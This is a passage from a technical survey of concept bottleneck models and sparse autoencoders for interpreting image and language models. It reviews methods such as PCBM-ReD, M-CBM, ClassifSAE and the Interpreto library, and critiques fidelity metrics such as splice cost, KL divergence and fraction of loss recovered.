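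A readable head is also easy to edit, and the edits change the model's predictions because this head makes them. Rao and colleagues trained one to tell land birds from waterbirds, using photographs in which every land bird was on land and every waterbird on water. They kept the five largest weights for each class. The resulting concepts included "sparrow", "crow" and "gull", but also "forest", "beach" and "canoeing". On test images that mixed birds and backgrounds, accuracy was 82.8%. Deleting the background concepts raised it to 89.4%, and raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 57.5% to 71.3%. Deleting the bird concepts instead lowered overall accuracy to 60.8%.

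### Rebuilding an image from phrases

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) uses an SAE only to find candidate concepts. Its method, PCBM-ReD, also cuts CLIP at the image encoder's output, but uses the larger ViT-L/14 version. For each SAE concept, one language model describes the 20 images that activate it most, and another summarises the descriptions into short phrases and rates the phrases. The method discards the low-rated phrases, then selects a set of the remaining ones whose text vectors can together rebuild the image vectors with as little error as possible.

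The phrases then replace the SAE's dictionary. PCBM-ReD writes an image vector z as

z = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + e

where t_j is the text vector of phrase j, w_j is its strength in this image, and e is the error term. It finds the strengths by *orthogonal matching pursuit*, which repeatedly adds the phrase that best matches what is still missing and refits all the strengths. It then drops e and passes the rest to a linear head. Each phrase's contribution follows from the same formula as for an SAE with a linear head, with t_j in place of the concept's direction.

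PCBM-ReD's head starts out as CLIP's own zero-shot classifier. Without further training, PCBM-ReD is a bottlenecked model with its original head, and it averages 69.73% accuracy over 11 datasets, which range from ImageNet to aircraft models, textures, satellite images and skin lesions. CLIP without the bottleneck averages 69.69%. After training on correct labels, PCBM-ReD averages 86.97%, against 87.38% for a linear probe. This gap of 0.41 points doesn't isolate the bottleneck's effect on accuracy, because the probe's figures come from an earlier paper and use CLIP's features before the projection into the shared space. On ImageNet, PCBM-ReD beats the probe, 84.48% to 83.90%.

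These results look less impressive given how many phrases they use. Gong and colleagues searched for the best number of non-zero strengths from 650 upwards. The shared space of ViT-L/14 has 768 dimensions, so any 768 linearly independent phrases could rebuild every image perfectly, even if they were unrelated to it. With 650 or more phrases, the error term is bound to be small and the explanation is hardly sparse. A reader shown the top three phrases sees a tiny part of the sum. Shorter lists seem possible, since accuracy nearly levelled off at 300 phrases in a test on three datasets.

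The phrases do not always describe the picture's class. The top three for a Tibetan terrier included "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes" and "an animal with a black-tipped tail", and the second phrase was also in the top three for a cockerel. In a survey, 39 volunteers still rated PCBM-ReD's explanations above those of an older method that asks a language model to invent concepts for each class, except for food.

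### Training detectors to match the names

Naming a concept after the fact leaves open whether it responds to what its name describes. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, treat each name as a hypothesis and train a new detector for it. Their method, M-CBM, cuts an ordinary image classifier just before its final layer and proceeds as follows:

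1. Train an SAE on the activations and remove concepts that are almost never active.
2. Show the language model GPT-4.1 ten images that activate a concept and ten that don't, and ask it for a name.
3. Have GPT-4.1 mark the named concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images.
4. Train a new layer on the frozen network's activations to predict these marks.
5. Train a sparse linear head on the new layer's outputs to predict the correct class.

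At prediction time, M-CBM uses neither the SAE nor the original head. It resembles the concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues, except that its concepts come from the SAE and a language model labels them.

The researchers tested M-CBM on CUB (200 bird species), ISIC 2018 (seven kinds of skin lesion) and ImageNet. Unlike CLIP, each frozen network here has its own trained head for comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent. "About 5 concepts" means five concepts account for 95% of an average class score, using a measure explained below.

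| Classifier | CUB | ISIC 2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| M-CBM, about 5 concepts | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| M-CBM, average over limits from 5 to 30 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 73.6 |
| DN-CBM (CLIP ResNet-50), about 5 concepts | 38.2 | 35.4 | 46.7 |

Under this restriction, DN-CBM's accuracy on ImageNet falls from the 72.9% that Rao and colleagues measured to 46.7%, so its high accuracy seems to depend on adding up many small contributions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because DN-CBM can only use CLIP's features, which weren't trained for these tasks.

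De Santis and colleagues also checked their SAEs by passing the decoded activations to the original head. The head kept about 98% of its accuracy on CUB and 97% on ImageNet, while M-CBM with five concepts kept 96% and 95%. Replacing the head wasn't necessary for accuracy, but it gives a short explanation made of concepts that someone has at least tried to match to their names. In one case, M-CBM misclassified a skin lesion because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. This identifies the cause of M-CBM's error, but the original network may not have made the same mistake.

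### Information leakage

*Information leakage* occurs when concept activations carry information about the class beyond the meaning of the concepts, and the head learns to use it. For example, a "yellow belly" detector might output 0.7 for goldfinches and 0.9 for canaries. Both values mean "yes", but a head can use the difference to tell the species apart.

De Santis and colleagues tested for leakage by replacing concept names with nonsense such as "bird pizza". They first tested VLG-CBM, an earlier method that assigns concepts to classes and uses an object detector to look for each concept only in images of its assigned classes. With nonsense names, VLG-CBM came close to the original network's accuracy on CUB while using only one or two concepts per prediction. If the labelling process can mark a concept as present only in images of cardinals, a detector trained on those labels is more or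 less a cardinal detector, regardless of the concept's name. When the researchers had the concepts labelled in all images, accuracy dropped with both nonsense and real names.

M-CBM avoids this problem because it labels its concepts without regard to class. Real concept names gave better accuracy than nonsense names when each prediction used three to five concepts, but about the same accuracy with ten or more. Good accuracy with that many concepts is therefore not evidence that the names are meaningful.

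The *number of contributing concepts* (NCC) measures how many concepts a classifier relies on. For one image and one class, a concept's contribution is its output multiplied by its weight. The count is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions, ignoring sign, add up to a fixed share of the total, usually 95%. If the contributions are 6, −3, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, the total without signs is 10. The first two add up to 9 and the third brings the sum to 9.5, so the count is 3. NCC is the average of this count over all images and classes.

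An older measure, NEC, counts the non-zero weights per class. With three classes and a limit of five weights each, the classifier can use at most 15 concepts for the whole dataset, however diverse the images are. A limit on NCC restricts only how many concepts matter for a typical decision, so the classifier can use different concepts to recognize a peeled pineapple and one in a field.

A low NCC makes explanations shorter and limits leakage, but can't rule it out. VLG-CBM had a very low NCC with nonsense concept names, because NCC doesn't measure how much class information each concept carries. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that models with random concepts still do far better than chance under a tight NCC limit.

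### Accurate predictions from meaningless concepts

Even concepts that nobody trained can support an accurate head. In the earlier made-up example, the activation was (3, 1) and the original score was 2z₁ − z₂ + 0.5 = 5.5. Two arbitrary mixtures of the coordinates, z₁ + z₂ = 4 and z₁ − 2z₂ = 1, could be named "pizza" and "tractor". A new head that adds these two values and 0.5 returns 5.5, and it matches the original score on every other input too. Its explanation would attribute 4 points to pizza and 1 to tractor. Perfect agreement with the original model therefore doesn't show that the names are right, either.

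Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove a general version of this. Suppose all activations lie in an m-dimensional subspace, so that z = Uy for some y with m coordinates, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors. Let the concepts be c = σ(Pz), where P is a random matrix with at least m rows and σ is an invertible function such as tanh. A head can then recover the activation exactly:

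z = U(PU)⁺σ⁻¹(c)

Here (PU)⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which undoes multiplication by PU. After this step, the head only has to apply the original classifier. Real activations don't lie exactly in such a subspace, but the paper argues that something similar holds if they lie near a curved surface of low dimension and the head is flexible enough.

In an experiment on CIFAR-100, heads trained on random concepts became more accurate as the number of concepts grew, and their accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Published methods that use meaningfully named concepts did only slightly better than heads trained on the same number of random concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that predictive performance is not enough evidence that a concept layer is good.

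One proposal is to test the concept layer itself. It calls the layer *faithful* if the layer's outputs match the true concepts as closely as possible, on average, over the images of the actual task. This is different from fidelity to the frozen model.

Testing this requires images whose concepts are known, so the researchers used artificial pictures of objects with a shape, a colour and a texture. For each concept layer, they compared a trained head with an *oracle head*, a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. The results, in percent:

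| How the concept layer learned its concepts | Concept accuracy | Trained head | Oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, images from the task | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Correct labels, unrelated abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Task images, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Task images, labels from the detector Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

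The trained head is almost perfect in every row, but the oracle head shows how badly some of the concept layers work. With labels from Grounding DINO, the oracle head is right 4% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing among the 36 classes. That row's 85% concept accuracy is also misleading, probably because most concepts are absent from any given object, so a detector that rarely finds anything is usually right.

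Random labelling errors did little harm because they cancel out. The paper shows that training on faulty labels still leads to the right concept layer if the errors are uncorrelated with the network's activations. If the labeller reports a boat whenever it sees water, the errors correlate with activations that represent water, and the concept layer learns the mistake. The researchers suggest ranking labellers by this correlation, but their results cast doubt on using it alone. Of the three labellers they tested, Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation (0.142) but the worst oracle result.

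When a concept layer was trained on a different set of images, a more convincing check is to train a classifier to distinguish the two sets by their activations. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the sets is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. This distance correlated with the rise in concept errors at more than 0.9, and computing it requires no concept labels for the task.

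The concept layers in these experiments learned from labelled examples instead of an SAE, but the same problems could affect SAE-based methods. M-CBM relies on labels from GPT-4.1, which matched human labels of bird attributes 69% of the time when it saw 25 images at once, as in M-CBM, and 74% when it saw them one by one. The human labels are noisy, so GPT-4.1's true accuracy is unclear, and the most important question is whether its errors follow a pattern. DN-CBM trains no detectors on labels, but it applies concepts found in web pictures to very different images, where the concepts' names may no longer be accurate.

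### Copying the model's own decisions

A new head can also learn from the frozen model's predictions. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) introduce ClassifSAE, which trains an SAE together with a linear classifier on top of a language model that already classifies texts. The classifier's targets are the labels the language model predicted, including the wrong ones.

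In GPT-type models, the cut comes after the second-to-last block, at the token just before the answer. In BERT-type models, it comes just before the classification layer. The SAE uses the top-k rule with k = 10. The linear classifier takes only 20 of the concepts as input, which pushes the SAE to encode the information that matters for the decision in those 20 and the rest of the activation in the others. A further penalty applies to any concept that is active in more than 10% of texts, because otherwise many concepts are active in nearly every text.

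To test whether the 20 concepts suffice, Le Bail and colleagues set all the others to zero, decode the result and run the rest of the language model on it. They then count how often the predicted label stays the same. This directly measures agreement for the original head, but it doesn't show how often the linear classifier agrees with the language model. In ClassifSAE, the new head mainly serves to shape the concepts.

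The researchers tested seven language models on news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and the sentiment of tweets. Averaged over these four datasets, the label stayed the same for between 95.9% and 98.4% of texts, depending on the model. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, since each dataset has only two to four possible labels. An ordinary top-k SAE, with 20 concepts selected after training, is a fairer baseline. Compared with it, ClassifSAE raised agreement from 88.9% to 96.4% for Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it from 98.1% to 95.9% for the smaller Pythia-1B.

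Deleting a single active concept changed the predicted label in 10–18% of cases with ClassifSAE and in 2–16% with the ordinary SAE. HI-Concept, a competing method that trains its concepts to have a large effect, reached 34% on one model, but the texts that activated its concepts had less in common. ClassifSAE also trains much faster, taking 14 minutes for Llama on the news data, compared with 84 for HI-Concept. It is faster because training never runs the language model's later layers, but this also means that training can't correct the concepts when the original head responds badly to the decoded activation.

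## One procedure for text classifiers and text generators

Interpreto, an open-source Python library, applies one procedure to both text classifiers and text generators and keeps the model's original head, whereas ClassifSAE works only for classifiers. The procedure splits the model, runs texts through the first part to collect activations, fits a concept model to them, labels the concepts, and estimates how much each concept contributes to the output (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, *Interpreto*, 2025).

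The concept model can be one of five kinds of SAE or a simpler factorisation such as PCA, k-means or NMF. Each has an encoder and a decoder, so the later steps are the same. Most of the library's worked examples use simple factorisations, which take minutes to fit, whereas a large SAE can take hours.

### Two models, step by step

Poché's *Classification Concept-based Explanation Tutorial* demonstrates the steps on a version of DistilBERT, a small BERT-type model, that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The library's paper applies most of the same steps to Qwen3-0.6B, a *causal language model*, which predicts each token from the ones before it.

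| | News classifier | Text generator |
|---|---|---|
| Split point | After the sixth and last layer | After the sixth of 28 layers |
| Texts | 1,000 news articles | 100 news articles |
| Activations | One per text | One per token |
| Concept model | ICA with 50 concepts, then Semi-NMF with 20 per class | Semi-NMF with 20 concepts |
| Output to explain | Score of a class | Probability of a token |

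ICA (independent component analysis) looks for directions whose strengths vary independently of each other across the texts. Semi-NMF is a version of NMF that allows negative numbers in the directions but not in the strengths.

The procedure uses different activations for the two models. BERT-type models put a special CLS token at the start of every text, and the classification head uses only that token's activation, so one vector per text is enough. A causal language model makes a prediction at every position, so the example collects a vector for every token and treats each one as a data point. Interpreto calls this choice the *granularity*, and can also average the vectors of the tokens in a word or sentence.

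Granularity affects how people can label the concepts. With one vector per token, they can look up the tokens on which a concept is strongest. A CLS vector describes a whole text and doesn't show which word activated the concept. The tutorial instead feeds the model each word as a separate text and lists the five words that activate a concept most. One-word texts are unusual inputs for a news classifier, and the lists are of mixed quality. One concept's words are clearly about sport: "phelps", "200-meter", "batter", "inning" and "homered". Another's are "betting", "saudi", "gambler", "shark" and "kidnapper".

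To get more specific concepts, Poché then fits a separate set for each class and has GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, label them. Many labels would suit almost any news article, such as the one for the top World concept, "Diverse topics unified by factual reporting and event-focused language". A few are more informative, such as one for Sci/Tech about environmental impacts and conservation.

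The text generator's labels have a similar problem. Five of the first ten are "Proper Noun Indicators", "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". Poché and colleagues acknowledge that labels can be vague and redundant. They also skip the last step for this model because they consider contributions less informative for describing a text generator as a whole than for describing a single prediction.

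They illustrate the intended use with a scenario in which a BERT classifier for six emotions keeps making mistakes, although the words that seem to drive its predictions look plausible. A user examines the concepts instead, notices that "fear" and "sadness" are poorly separated, and eventually discovers that the data sources number the classes inconsistently. The concepts provided only a clue to the problem, and counting which emotions the model mistook for which might have revealed it sooner.

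### What bypasses the concepts

In the news classifier, the cut comes after the last layer and the head uses only the vector at the CLS position, so replacing that vector sends the whole prediction through the concepts. With an earlier cut, replacing it would not be enough. The remaining layers use *attention*, which moves information between positions, so they could still use the original activations of the other tokens.

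The same applies to a text generator unless the decoded activations replace the originals at every position. According to Interpreto's *ModelWithSplitPoints* documentation, the library's CLS setting encodes the first token of each text. The default setting encodes every token except special ones, such as end-of-text markers and the padding that makes texts equal in length. A third setting includes the special tokens.

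The contribution method's documentation doesn't specify what the later layers receive at positions that the library hasn't encoded. The simplest design would leave the original activations there. Information at the special tokens would then bypass the concept layer without being attributed to any concept, and the bottlenecked model would look more faithful than its concepts alone could make it. Anyone who reports fidelity for a text generator should therefore state which positions they replaced.

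Averaging also loses information. Suppose a word has two tokens, with activations (4, 0) and (2, 2). At word granularity, the encoder receives only their average, (3, 1). Even an autoencoder that reconstructs (3, 1) perfectly can't recover the two original vectors, so some fidelity loss can come from the choice of granularity rather than from the concepts.

### Gradients through the decoder

To get contributions, Interpreto composes the decoder D with the original head g, which gives the concept-to-output function γ from the image classifier:

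γ(c) = g(D(c)), evaluated at c = E(h(x))

By default, it then applies the gradient-times-input rule:

contribution of concept i = c_i × ∂γ/∂c_i

The library computes the slopes ∂γ/∂c_i by backpropagation through g and the decoder, so both must be differentiable. The encoder doesn't have to be, because it only supplies the values of c.

With a linear decoder, the slope has a simple form:

∂γ/∂c_i = ∇g(ẑ)·d_i

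Here ∇g(ẑ) gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate of the decoded activation ẑ, and d_i is the concept's direction. If the head isn't affine, these sensitivities can differ from those at the original activation z.

In a text generator, g receives activations from many positions, and each concept contributes separately at each one. If the text has 40 tokens and there are 20 concepts, a single predicted token has 800 contributions. The news classifier has one vector per text, so its 50 concepts make 50 contributions to each class score.

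Contributions from this rule add up exactly if the head is affine, but neither model has an affine head. In Qwen3-0.6B, 22 layers follow the cut. DistilBERT's classification head is much smaller, but it has a ReLU between two linear layers.

A single ReLU is enough to cause trouble. In the made-up example, the original activation was (3, 1), the decoded one was (2.8, 0.5) and the head was 2z₁ − z₂ + 0.5. Suppose the head is instead

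g(z) = ReLU(2z₁ − z₂ − 5.05).

For the original activation, the value inside the brackets is 5 − 5.05 = −0.05, so the output is 0 and small changes to the activation don't affect it. For the decoded activation, the value is 5.1 − 5.05 = 0.05, so the ReLU is active. The slopes for the first two concepts are 2 and −1, and their contributions are 5.6 and −0.5. These add up to 5.1, although the bottlenecked model's output is only 0.05. At the original activation, every slope is zero, so the same rule would give every concept a contribution of zero.

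### Class scores and token probabilities

For classifiers, Interpreto explains the class scores before their conversion to probabilities (the *logits*). For text generators, it explains the probabilities of the most likely tokens. A user can also select particular outputs. The difference matters because a token's probability depends on the scores of all its competitors. If ℓ_j is the logit of token j and p_j its probability, then

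∂p_j/∂c_i = p_j × (∂ℓ_j/∂c_i − Σ_k p_k ∂ℓ_k/∂c_i)

The sum is the average slope over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A concept therefore raises a token's probability only if it raises that token's logit by more than this average.

For example, suppose a model gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 50% each, and one unit of a concept raises their logits by 2 and 3. The concept's slope is 2 for the logit of "cat" but 0.5 × (2 − 2.5) = −0.25 for the probability of "cat". Both results are correct, but a reader who expects contributions to mean the same thing for both kinds of model could easily get the sign wrong.

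Contributions to a probability also shrink when the model is nearly certain. If "cat" has a probability of 99% and the logit slopes stay the same, their probability-weighted average is 2.01 and the probability slope is 0.99 × (2 − 2.01), or about −0.01, which is 25 times smaller than before. A concept can therefore help make a prediction nearly certain and still have a tiny contribution to it.

### What normalisation hides

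By default, Interpreto also *normalises* the contributions by dividing each by the sum of their absolute values. The absolute values of 5.6 and −0.5 sum to 6.1, so these contributions become about 0.92 and −0.08.

These shares don't show the bottlenecked model's score of 5.6, the 0.5 that came from the bias, or the original model's score of 5.5. The ReLU head above produces the same shares, although its bottlenecked output is 0.05 and its original output is 0, so a reader who sees only the shares can't tell the two cases apart. In a text generator, normalisation also hides how contributions shrink near certainty, because it scales up tiny contributions to the same total as large ones.

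The documentation is ambiguous about how normalisation works when a text has several tokens. It describes scaling over both concepts and positions, but also a total of 1 for each element of the text. If each token has its own total of 1, a comma that hardly affects the prediction gets the same total weight as the decisive word, and only comparisons between concepts at the same token make sense.

In the tutorial, Poché also removes the signs when he ranks concepts for a class, because he averages the absolute values of the normalised contributions over all 1,000 texts. The concept with "phelps" and "homered" comes first for Sports, with a share of 0.111, but it also comes first for Sci/Tech, with 0.057. Most likely, the concept is strong in sports articles and counts heavily against Sci/Tech there. Like the total Sobol index, these averages can't show whether a concept counts for or against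 a class.

The credit is also spread widely. An even split among a class's 20 concepts would give each a share of 0.05. The top five for World each have between 0.078 and 0.088, so they dominate only slightly.

For a single text, the tutorial keeps each concept's sign, sorts the concepts from most positive to most negative, and prints only the first five. The model assigns a sentence about cheap bio-engineered running shoes to Sci/Tech, and the five concepts listed for it have a combined share of 43%. A concept that counted strongly against Sci/Tech wouldn't appear in the list.

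Users can turn normalisation off to get the raw contributions. To see the gap between 5.5 and 5.6, they still have to run both the original model and the bottlenecked model and compare the outputs.

### Testing the concept model

Interpreto offers several metrics for evaluating the concept model, but none of its reconstruction metrics measures fidelity loss. Its *Concepts Reconstruction Metrics* documentation lists an option to compare logits, but the code raises an error unless the user compares activations.

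The first reconstruction measure is called MSE (mean squared error), but its documented formula sums the distances between the original and decoded activations without squaring or averaging them, so its value grows with the number of texts. The tutorial reports a value of 165.9 for ICA on 1,000 test articles. As Poché points out, this number means little alone, and it is useful only for comparing concept models on the same activations.

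The second, called FID, compares the whole collection of original activations with all the decoded ones. It uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which is roughly how far the values in one collection would have to move to turn it into the other. FID can miss serious errors. For example, an autoencoder that swapped the reconstructions of a sports article and a business article would leave the collection unchanged and get a perfect score, even though both predictions would probably be wrong.

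Sparsity is meant to measure how few concepts are active. For ICA with 50 concepts, the tutorial reports a sparsity of 1.0 and a sparsity ratio of 0.02. The 1.0 probably means that all the concepts are active, because ICA encodes with a linear map, which gives almost every concept a non-zero value. It can't mean one active concept per text, although the two figures together suggest that.

An SAE isn't automatically sparse. An example in Interpreto's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* documentation trains a standard SAE with 100 concepts on word activations from Qwen3-0.6B. It uses the library's default loss, which is reconstruction error alone, with no L1 penalty. The SAE's code is also much narrower than the model's 1,024-dimensional activations, whereas a typical SAE's code is wider than the activations it encodes.

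### Would another training run give the same explanation?

*Stability* measures whether a concept model finds the same directions when it is trained again, for example with a different random seed. According to Interpreto's *Concepts Dictionary Metrics* documentation, the metric pairs each direction from one training run with a direction from the other so that the pairs match as closely as possible, then averages their cosine similarities. A score of 1 means the directions are identical.

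To see why this matters for contributions, take the two active directions from the made-up example, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose a second training run finds (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) instead. The best pairing has cosine similarities of 1 and 0.6, so the stability is 0.8. Both dictionaries can produce the same decoded activation:

(2.8, 0.5) = 2.8 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1)

(2.8, 0.5) ≈ 2.13 × (1, 0) + 0.83 × (0.8, 0.6)

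With the original affine head, both dictionaries give a score of 5.6. The first dictionary's contributions are 5.6 and −0.5, while the second's are about 4.27 and 0.83, so the second concept lowers the score in the first dictionary but raises it in the second. Reconstruction error and fidelity loss are identical in the two cases, so neither measure can show which explanation is better.

SAEs are prone to this problem. The library's documentation cites Paulo and Belrose's 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. The Kempner Institute's *Archetypal SAEs* uses the same kind of matching to study instability in SAEs for large vision models.

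In the tutorial, ICA gets a perfect stability of 1.0, but this comes from a single retraining on the same data with the same settings. If the random seed was also the same, the result could not have differed. The documentation's example is a better test because it trains ten models with different seeds and averages the stability over all pairs.

### Can a language model use the explanation?

None of these measures tests whether an explanation helps anyone understand the model. Poché and colleagues suggest judging an explanation by whether it lets people simulate the model, which means predicting which concepts a text will activate and predicting the output from those concepts. *ConSim*, a metric that Poché and others introduced in 2025, automates this test by using a language model in place of people. The language model predicts the classifier's answers with and without the concept explanation.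 If the explanation is useful, the predictions should be more accurate with it.

ConSim tests the concepts, their labels and their importance scores together. It compares the predictions with the original classifier's outputs, including its mistakes. If the concepts describe the bottlenecked model well but the original model behaves differently, the score should fall.

The tutorial runs ConSim on the news classifier with the 50 ICA concepts, and GPT-4.1-nano makes the predictions. The score, averaged over ten random selections of articles, is 0.28 without the explanation and 0.29 with it. Poché reports no spread across the ten runs, so the improvement of 0.01 could easily be chance. The code also divides by ten even if some runs fail, which could make both scores too low but wouldn't change which one is higher.

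Poché concludes that these concepts weren't really interpretable and that the ConSim results support this. This is the library author's own demonstration, with one classifier and one concept model. It doesn't include an SAE, so it can't show whether SAEs explain a classifier better than simpler factorisations do.

The concepts may be only partly responsible for the poor result. Poché and colleagues note that when a concept makes no sense, there is no good way to tell whether the problem lies in the model, the concept model or the label. In ConSim, GPT-4.1-nano may also be too weak to use a good explanation. In this run, it received average importance scores without signs. The "phelps" concept ranked first for both Sports and Sci/Tech, with no indication that it might count against one of them.

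## Next-token prediction from reconstructed activations

Interpreto users have to compare the bottlenecked model with the original themselves. For language models, the standard test is to insert, or *splice in*, the SAE at one layer, run the model on ordinary text and measure how well it still predicts the next token. Researchers usually replace the activation at every position except padding, so that no information bypasses the concepts.

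When researchers insert the autoencoder halfway through a transformer, the original head is the second half of the network. They can't determine how this head responds to a reconstruction error from a single weight matrix, as they can for the last layer of ResNet-50, so they measure the fidelity loss directly.

### Cross-entropy, perplexity and KL divergence

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. *Cross-entropy* is the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score 0. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy. A model with a perplexity of 50 does as well as one that always splits its probability evenly among 50 tokens, one of which is correct.

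Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, define *splice cost* as the rise in cross-entropy when an SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations. When they spliced an SAE into GPT-2, the cross-entropy rose from 3.9578 to 4.0383, a splice cost of 0.0805. The perplexity rose from 52.3 to 56.7, a factor of e^0.0805, or about 1.084.

Splice cost depends on how well each model predicts the text, so it can be zero even when the models disagree. Suppose a text has two tokens to predict, with two candidates for each. The original model gives the correct candidate a probability of 80% for the first token and 20% for the second, and the bottlenecked model does the reverse. Both have a cross-entropy of 0.92 nats per token, so the splice cost is zero, although the models favor different candidates both times.

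The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the two models directly. If p_j is the original model's probability for token j and q_j is the bottlenecked model's, then

KL = Σ_j p_j ln(p_j / q_j)

The KL divergence is zero only if the two models agree on every token's probability. In the example it is 0.83 at both positions. If the original model had written the text by sampling from its own probabilities, the expected splice cost would equal the KL divergence. On text written by people, the two values can differ, and splice cost can be negative if the SAE's errors happen to improve the predictions.

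KL is the better measure when applying an explanation of the bottlenecked model to the original, for the same reason that a classifier's agreement with the original matters more than its accuracy. Gao and colleagues used both KL and cross-entropy, and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports them side by side. Many comparisons give only cross-entropy or a score derived from it.

### Why the recovered fraction flatters

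The most common derived score is the *fraction of loss recovered*. It sets the SAE against a crude alternative, which is to replace the activations with zeros. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use this definition, where H stands for cross-entropy:

loss recovered = (H_zero − H_SAE) / (H_zero − H_original)

The score is 1 minus the ratio of the loss increase from splicing in the SAE to the loss increase from zeroing the activations. A score of 1 means that splicing in the SAE does not increase the loss, and 0 means that it increases the loss as much as zeroing does.

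Suppose that zeroing the layer raised GPT-2's cross-entropy to 10, which is plausible because guessing evenly among its 50,257 tokens would give 10.8. The SAE would then recover (10 − 4.038) / (10 − 3.958), or 98.7% of the loss, while raising perplexity by 8%. With the same baseline, a score of 95% would correspond to a 35% rise in perplexity, and a score of 90% to an 83% rise.

The score makes an SAE look better than it is because zeroing the residual stream is a weak baseline. Zeroing erases everything the earlier layers computed, including which tokens the text contains, so the later layers receive the same input for every text. An SAE that preserves only rough information about the text will easily beat that baseline.

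Gao and colleagues raised this objection in 2024. When they inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the resulting cross-entropy was what they would expect from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. They consider the compute comparison more natural. It makes the SAE look much worse because cross-entropy falls slowly as training compute grows, so even a small rise in cross-entropy can correspond to a large reduction in compute.

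A high score can also accompany a poor reconstruction. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reports an ordinary SAE for the small model Pythia-70M that recovers 94.7% of the loss, although its average error is 34% of the activation's length. Researchers still often treat scores near 1 as evidence of an accurate reconstruction. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), for example, describes values close to 1.0 as near-lossless.

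Loss-recovered scores from different places in a network aren't comparable, because the baseline, the loss increase from zeroing the activations, changes. Suppose splicing in an SAE raises the loss by 0.05. If the SAE reconstructs the residual stream, and zeroing the stream raises the loss by 6, the score is 99%. If it reconstructs the output of a single attention layer, and zeroing that output raises the loss by only 0.2, the score is 75%.

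### Splice costs in nine models

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstruction of it. Perplexity rose from 25 to 40, an increase of 0.47 nats in cross-entropy loss. They took this as confirmation that their SAEs missed some of the information in the activations, and suggested training SAEs to preserve the model's outputs.

Delisle and Tan's more recent measurements cover nine models. For each model, they trained top-k SAEs on the residual stream after a middle layer, with 64 active concepts per token and four times as many concepts as dimensions. The training data was 5 million tokens from Wikipedia articles. They then measured the splice cost of one SAE per model on about 18,000 predictions. The last two columns show results for a modified SAE with a *bypass*, explained below.

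| Model | Cross-entropy | Splice cost | Rise in perplexity | Splice cost with bypass | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 8.4% | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 19.2% | 0.175 | 0.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 17.3% | 0.147 | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 11.4% | 0.097 | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 26.9% | 0.213 | 10.6% |
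| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 9.3% | 0.086 | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 12.2% | 0.065 | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 9.3% | 0.084 | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 8.4% | 0.078 | 2.8% |

Pythia-70M's perplexity rises by 19% here, compared with 60% in 2023. Some of the difference is probably due to progress, but the layer, the training text and the type of SAE also differ.

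The harm that splicing does to prediction doesn't follow model size. It is more than twice as large in Pythia-6.9B as in Pythia-1.4B, but among the smallest in Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of the three. Even the smallest effect in the table is an 8% rise in perplexity from replacing a single layer. Still, these SAEs are small and briefly trained. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens, 8,000 times as many as were used here.

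### Massive activations

Qwen-2.5-7B gains far more from the bypass than any other model because of its *massive activations*. These are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream, at a few tokens, often the first one in a text. Early feed-forward layers produce them largely regardless of the text's content, so they carry little information about it, but the model depends on them. They draw later layers' attention to those tokens, which researchers call *attention sinks*.

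They are so large that most of the variation among activations lies along one direction, the *first principal component* (PC1). Its share of the variance ranges from 69% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan call the rest the *content variance*.

This makes explained variance very misleading. In Qwen, the content variance is only 0.112% of the total. The SAE leaves 33% of it unexplained, but that is only 0.037% of the total, so the SAE appears to explain 99.96% of the variance. Gemma-2-9B's SAE explains only 93.3% but has a lower splice cost. The unexplained share of the content variance is less misleading, but it doesn't predict splice cost across models either. Pythia-70M has the lowest share, at 11%, but the second-highest splice cost.

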